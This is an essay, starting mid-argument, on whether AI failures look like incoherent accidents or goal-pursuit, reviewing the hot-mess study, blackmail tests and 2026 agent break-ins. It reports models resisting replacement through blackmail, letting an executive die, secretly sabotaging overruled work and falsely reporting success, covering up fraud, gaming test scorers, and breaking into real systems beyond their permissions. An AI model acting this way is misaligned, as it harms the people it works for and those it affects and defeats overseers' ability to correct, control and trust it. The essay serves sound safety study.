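The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made smaller errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

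In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts. If a model's attempts are independent, averaging $E$ of them divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. For example, with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three attempts reduces the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 0.5, and averaging 30 reduces error-incoherence to about 0.09. Scattered mistakes are therefore easier to correct than consistent ones, provided that someone can collect the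 attempts before acting on any of them. Averaging does not help if an agent has already acted, for example by deleting a customer's files.

### A share of a shrinking error

RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a share, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Invented figures show how.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
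| Larger model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The larger model has higher error-incoherence, although its answers have half the variance. Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance both fall as models grow. Larger models therefore answer more consistently in the everyday sense. The study examines the nature of the errors that remain.

RobertM adds that a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent on this measure. Sohl-Dickstein agreed in his reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. Another author of the paper admitted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The team then revised its online summary.

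They still disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM says the paper emphasizes its results selectively, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, it fell for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly for the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein answers that it rose clearly in two of the paper's three main settings. But those two are the survey of opinions and the imitation experiment, whose largest network had only about 5 million adjustable values, compared with up to 32 billion in Qwen3. His more modest conclusion, that larger models don't consistently have lower error-incoherence, fits the evidence better.

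The result about length is more robust, but critics doubt that it is informative. Imran finds it obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for them to make models pursue wrong goals more. However, a model can make more mistakes without its mistakes becoming more scattered. If a model passes a software test in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The total error is $1-p$, so the error-incoherence for that test is $p$. If the model never passes the test, all of its error is bias. If harder tasks made a model fail every test more often, its error-incoherence on each test would go down.

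*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* gives a better alternative explanation. A short chain of reasoning may make only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer chains can support several. The answers from long attempts would then vary because of the question, whichever model was answering it. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

Under the software formula, a model that can never fix a certain bug also gets the same score as one that deliberately leaves it in every time. RobertM makes a similar point about the imitation experiment, where the smaller networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The bias in these experiments is therefore a poor measure of how often a model pursues the wrong goal.

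### From test answers to long-term goals

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. Their method needs tasks with definite correct answers, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals.

RobertM complains that the paper largely ignores systems that hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such behavior counts as bias, because the system would consistently produce an outcome that nobody intended. That is true once the system acts on its hidden goal. But if it behaves well whenever researchers are testing it, its only errors in the tests will be unintentional and may well be scattered, in which case the measure would not detect the hidden goal.

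The study may still bear on the question. One commenter reasoned that a system with great skill and the wrong goal would usually know how best to achieve it, so it would fail the same way each time. Scattered failures are therefore slight evidence against the idea that skill develops ahead of good goals. The same commenter thought a fair summary would call the study "extremely weak evidence" that far more capable AI will be confused more often than it schemes, which seems about right.

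Variation can also be part of a good strategy. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would give different answers to the same question. This doesn't affect a science test with one right answer, but it would make the measure misleading in negotiations or conflicts, where predictability can be a weakness.

Other commenters pointed out that AI companies are deliberately training systems to work on long, difficult projects, which a system can't finish unless it sticks to a plan. Sohl-Dickstein answers that the companies are trying to reduce the total error and pay little attention to how it divides into bias and variance. Both points can be true, because a system could follow a plan for a week whenever it succeeds and still fail in a different way each time it doesn't.

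Even on the hot-mess view, training can produce consistent bad behaviour. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system will pursue it more reliably. A programming agent rewarded only for passing automatic tests might learn to exploit flaws in the tests every time. Hägele and colleagues expect errors of this kind to dominate as other errors shrink, so they want researchers to pay more attention to what training actually rewards.

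The study's main models came out in the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Sohl-Dickstein expects the measured trends to extend to these models and beyond, because other trends in machine learning have often held from very small models to very large ones. RobertM doubts that trends in such small models reveal much about superintelligent ones. *Utility Engineering* reported that more capable LLMs had more coherent preferences, and Tak and colleagues found that reasoning helped models satisfy the consistency axioms. Both findings are compatible with the hot-mess results, because a model can have stable preferences and still make scattered mistakes in physics.

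In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed that people should worry more about AI pursuing the wrong goal if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether a system keeps working towards the same goal across different tasks and over many days, because repeating a test question 30 times can't show it.

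## Should we expect advanced AI to behave like HAL?

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in a position much like HAL's to test whether they would harm someone to protect a goal. Most of them resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. Newer Claude models do not resort to blackmail in that test. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests run by their developers. Some were pursuing a test score too hard, and others had partly misunderstood where they were.

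### HAL's position in an office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes experiments on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read all the email of a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle would wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement with the opposite goal. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair.

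In *Claude is HAL*, Reagle found Alex so similar to HAL that he thought the researchers should have named the executive Dave. Both had conflicting orders, faced disconnection and controlled something that people relied on, though HAL controlled a spaceship and Alex an email account. Their conflicts also differed, because HAL's orders conflicted over honesty and secrecy, whereas Alex's goal conflicted with its employer's new plans.

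The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals separately. In one version, the replacement had the same goals as Alex but worked better. In another, Alex was safe from replacement but could leak secret blueprints to a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflict only |
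|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, in a single run. The pressures therefore caused the behaviour, but the models responded to them differently. GPT-4.1's behaviour fits Omohundro's argument that a system has reason to keep running so that it can achieve its goal. It blackmailed Kyle when its goal was at stake but accepted a replacement that shared its goals. Claude Opus 4 usually resisted even that replacement, although an agent that cared only about results should have welcomed it.

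Some models' written reasoning included statements that self-preservation was critical, while others' included doubts that the replacement really had the same goals. Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a drive to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. HAL's motives are similarly uncertain.

A more extreme version resembled HAL's killing of the hibernating astronauts. Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the call more than 1% of the time when they had no reason to let Kyle die, since those models might have misunderstood the situation.

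### How contrived was the test?

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was artificial. The emails implied colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and nobody could reach the chief executive in time, so blackmail looked like the only way to protect the goal. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Because the affair and the shutdown appeared close together, a model might have treated the affair as a clue it was supposed to use. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

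In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes a commentator on a test which suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line in the instructions. The commentator was not reassured, because many people who instruct AI agents will write careless lines of their own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers who hoped for a striking result relied too much on anecdotes. This criticism applies less to Anthropic's main results, which include control conditions and 100 runs per model, than to the alarming quotations that newspapers took from them.

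To check whether the models were only playing along with an obvious test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. They ran this version 500 times. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake. But a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its choice, and the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached.

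The test also shows that a simple prohibition is not enough to prevent harmful behavior. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs when it was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage. A ban on disclosing confidential information reduced leaks only from 96% to 75%.

An article in Lawfare argues that these models are best understood as agents responding to incentives, much as a court infers a guilty mind from what a defendant did. That describes individual runs well but explains less of the variation between goals. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals. It leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, but in only 9% when its goal was practical results. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal would leak whenever leaking served that goal. The model seems instead to have responded to the kind of character each instruction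 suggested.

### Gaps in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude behaved this way. It considers whether Claude's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concludes that the training had mostly failed to cover this kind of situation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools such as email. The paper suggests that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from text about how an AI behaves in one.

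In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it misbehaved fairly often even as Claude. This suggests that its safety training tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

To fill the gap, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values and why the harmful act was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%.

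A different set of examples worked just as well with about a 28th of the text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so none of them showed an AI resisting temptation. Because the advice examples were unlike the test scenarios, the model is more likely to have learned something general. Training on the test scenarios themselves might only have taught it to recognise them.

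In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should think and behave. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later training by reward.

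According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test. This perfect score calls for some caution because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar ones. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the test, which Anthropic published in 2025. Experiments on Claude's "desperate" vector also showed that changing a model's internal state can make blackmail much more likely.

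### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In a post on X, Anthropic more firmly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) calls the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

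The experiments with good stories can't establish that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. The name test shows that Claude fell back on something, but not where that came from. Its training data also included many stories in which a desperate human employee threatens the boss, and it could have learned blackmail from those even without stories about HAL.

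A better test is to train models from scratch on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a small language model. Each version answered questions in which an AI could take either an acceptable action or a harmful one. The researchers had written thousands of documents about AIs in situations similar to those in some of the questions, but none for the rest, and added these documents to the training text of two versions.

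| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the strongest evidence that writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed news and general discussion of AI as well as fictional characters such as HAL, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from fiction. The 31% that remained must have some other source. Adding stories and articles about bad AIs had only a small effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. After the usual later training, the version with those additions behaved better than the ordinary one, while the version with good examples kept most of its advantage.

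These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not hold for a large model that acts on its own. The results suggest that HAL's story contributes to the problem, if at all, only as part of a much larger body of writing, and that developers can do more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones.

### Secrets without lies

The rules that developers now publish for their models avoid HAL's conflict between honesty and secrecy by treating silence and lying differently.

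Both OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution give the most authority to the model's developer, and generally give more to the business that builds a product with the model than to the person using the product. A business can tell the model to keep something confidential. The model may then decline to answer a user's questions about it, but should not lie. Both documents also tell models not to resist being shut down.

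Under such rules, HAL would have had a fourth option, which was to tell Bowman that it was not allowed to discuss some things about the mission. It could then have kept the secret without lying or killing anyone. Mission Control might not have liked Bowman learning that a secret existed, but the rules permit that disclosure. If the astronauts had then decided to disconnect HAL, it should have let them.

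Models may not follow the rules, however. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes lines from Claude's constitution against secret sabotage, against deceiving the people it works for, and against behaving differently when it thinks nobody is watching. The paper then describes a simulated research project in which an AI agent objected to an experiment and its managers overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it made sure that the experiment did nothing, reported that the experiment had finished successfully, and admitted the sabotage only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

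Ten of the other 11 models never sabotaged the work secretly, but several often interfered openly, which still meant overriding the people in charge. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. Google has published no comparable rules for Gemini, but we can't conclude from this comparison that rules made the difference, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that made particular models fail.

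Another scenario set honesty against obedience, a conflict similar to HAL's. GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 from money due to investors, and it resolved the conflict in opposite ways in two runs. In one, it wrote a suspicious investor a friendly reply that left out the payment, and later removed the payment from the records, but refused to invent a board approval. In the other, it recognised the fraud and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

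### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised message board. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board, and that agents worked for days on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheating.

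At least one agent refused. A reader of the forum version of the report quoted a passage saying that this agent called another agent's actions malicious. The same discussion includes criticism of the strict terms OpenAI set for the investigators.

The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

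- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Its harmful code ran on 15 real systems.
- An experimental model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

By September 2026, Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and a much larger search had found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that none of the models had decided to break out. That same month, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an agent had got past the controls on a government statistics site,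 though investigators found no patient records among the files it accessed.

More cases have emerged since. On 15 October, India's computer emergency agency, Cert-In, announced that AI companies had told it about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and read Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had noticed. An official quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers and called the damage relatively limited.

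In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an AI agent that tried to steal access credentials from the AI company Perplexity, which blocked it. The agent may have been following its owner's orders, in which case it was not acting like HAL. Cert-In had separately found criminals using AI agents to attack Indian companies for money.

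### Single-minded or confused?

The Hugging Face incident looks most like the single-minded pursuit of a goal, because agents that were merely confused would be unlikely to work together for days towards the same result. But the goal was much smaller than HAL's mission. The agents were trying to get a test to accept their answers, and they treated another company's security as an obstacle.

Confusion explains more of what happened in Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic had given the models the false belief that they were offline. In July the company blamed the set-up more than the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed "motivated reasoning" and recklessness. The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where it was supposed to have internet access, so a false belief about being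 offline can't be the whole explanation.

Even so, the false belief was a poor excuse. As with the ship's computer and its leak alarm, a small chance of serious harm is reason enough to stop. If, for example, harming a real company is 100 times as bad as completing the exercise is good, a model 95% sure it was in a simulation should still have stopped. Mythos 5 noticed evidence that its target was real but explained it away, partly because it thought the date on the systems, 2026, looked staged. On Kubrick's account, HAL similarly explained away evidence that it had made a mistake.

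Anthropic suspects that cheating during training contributed to the recklessness. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems to succeed at its task. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. These results make the explanation plausible for the real incidents but don't prove it, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause. So little is known about the Australian and Indian cases that they could belong on either side.

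Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that HAL is dangerous because it obeys too well, and that the greater risk comes from machines that do exactly what people ask. The Hugging Face agents partly fit this view, since they were pursuing the score they had been given. But the agents in India exceeded their authority, and the models in the blackmail test often ignored a direct order. An AI system can follow its goal too literally while disregarding the limits attached to it.

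### What the HAL picture costs

People who imagine that an AI system is incapable of error, as HAL claims to be, may not check its work. Gemini's report of a successful experiment was calm, well organised and misleading, and the researchers in the story would have relied on it if the project leader had asked only whether the job was finished. GPT-5.5's reply to the investor was equally smooth. These models learned to write fluently first, so fluency is weak evidence that a particular statement is true. Checking the payment against the bank records would have revealed more than studying the tone of the email.

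People who expect AI to become murderous like HAL may look for the wrong warning signs. A monitor that checked for hatred of humans or plans to survive would have missed most of the incidents in 2026, when models were mostly trying to finish the task in front of them. Anthropic's new safeguards depend less on motive. One monitor blocks a model's action if the model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, whatever its reasons.

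Anthropic also asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, whereas the false statement would show only that somebody made a mistake.
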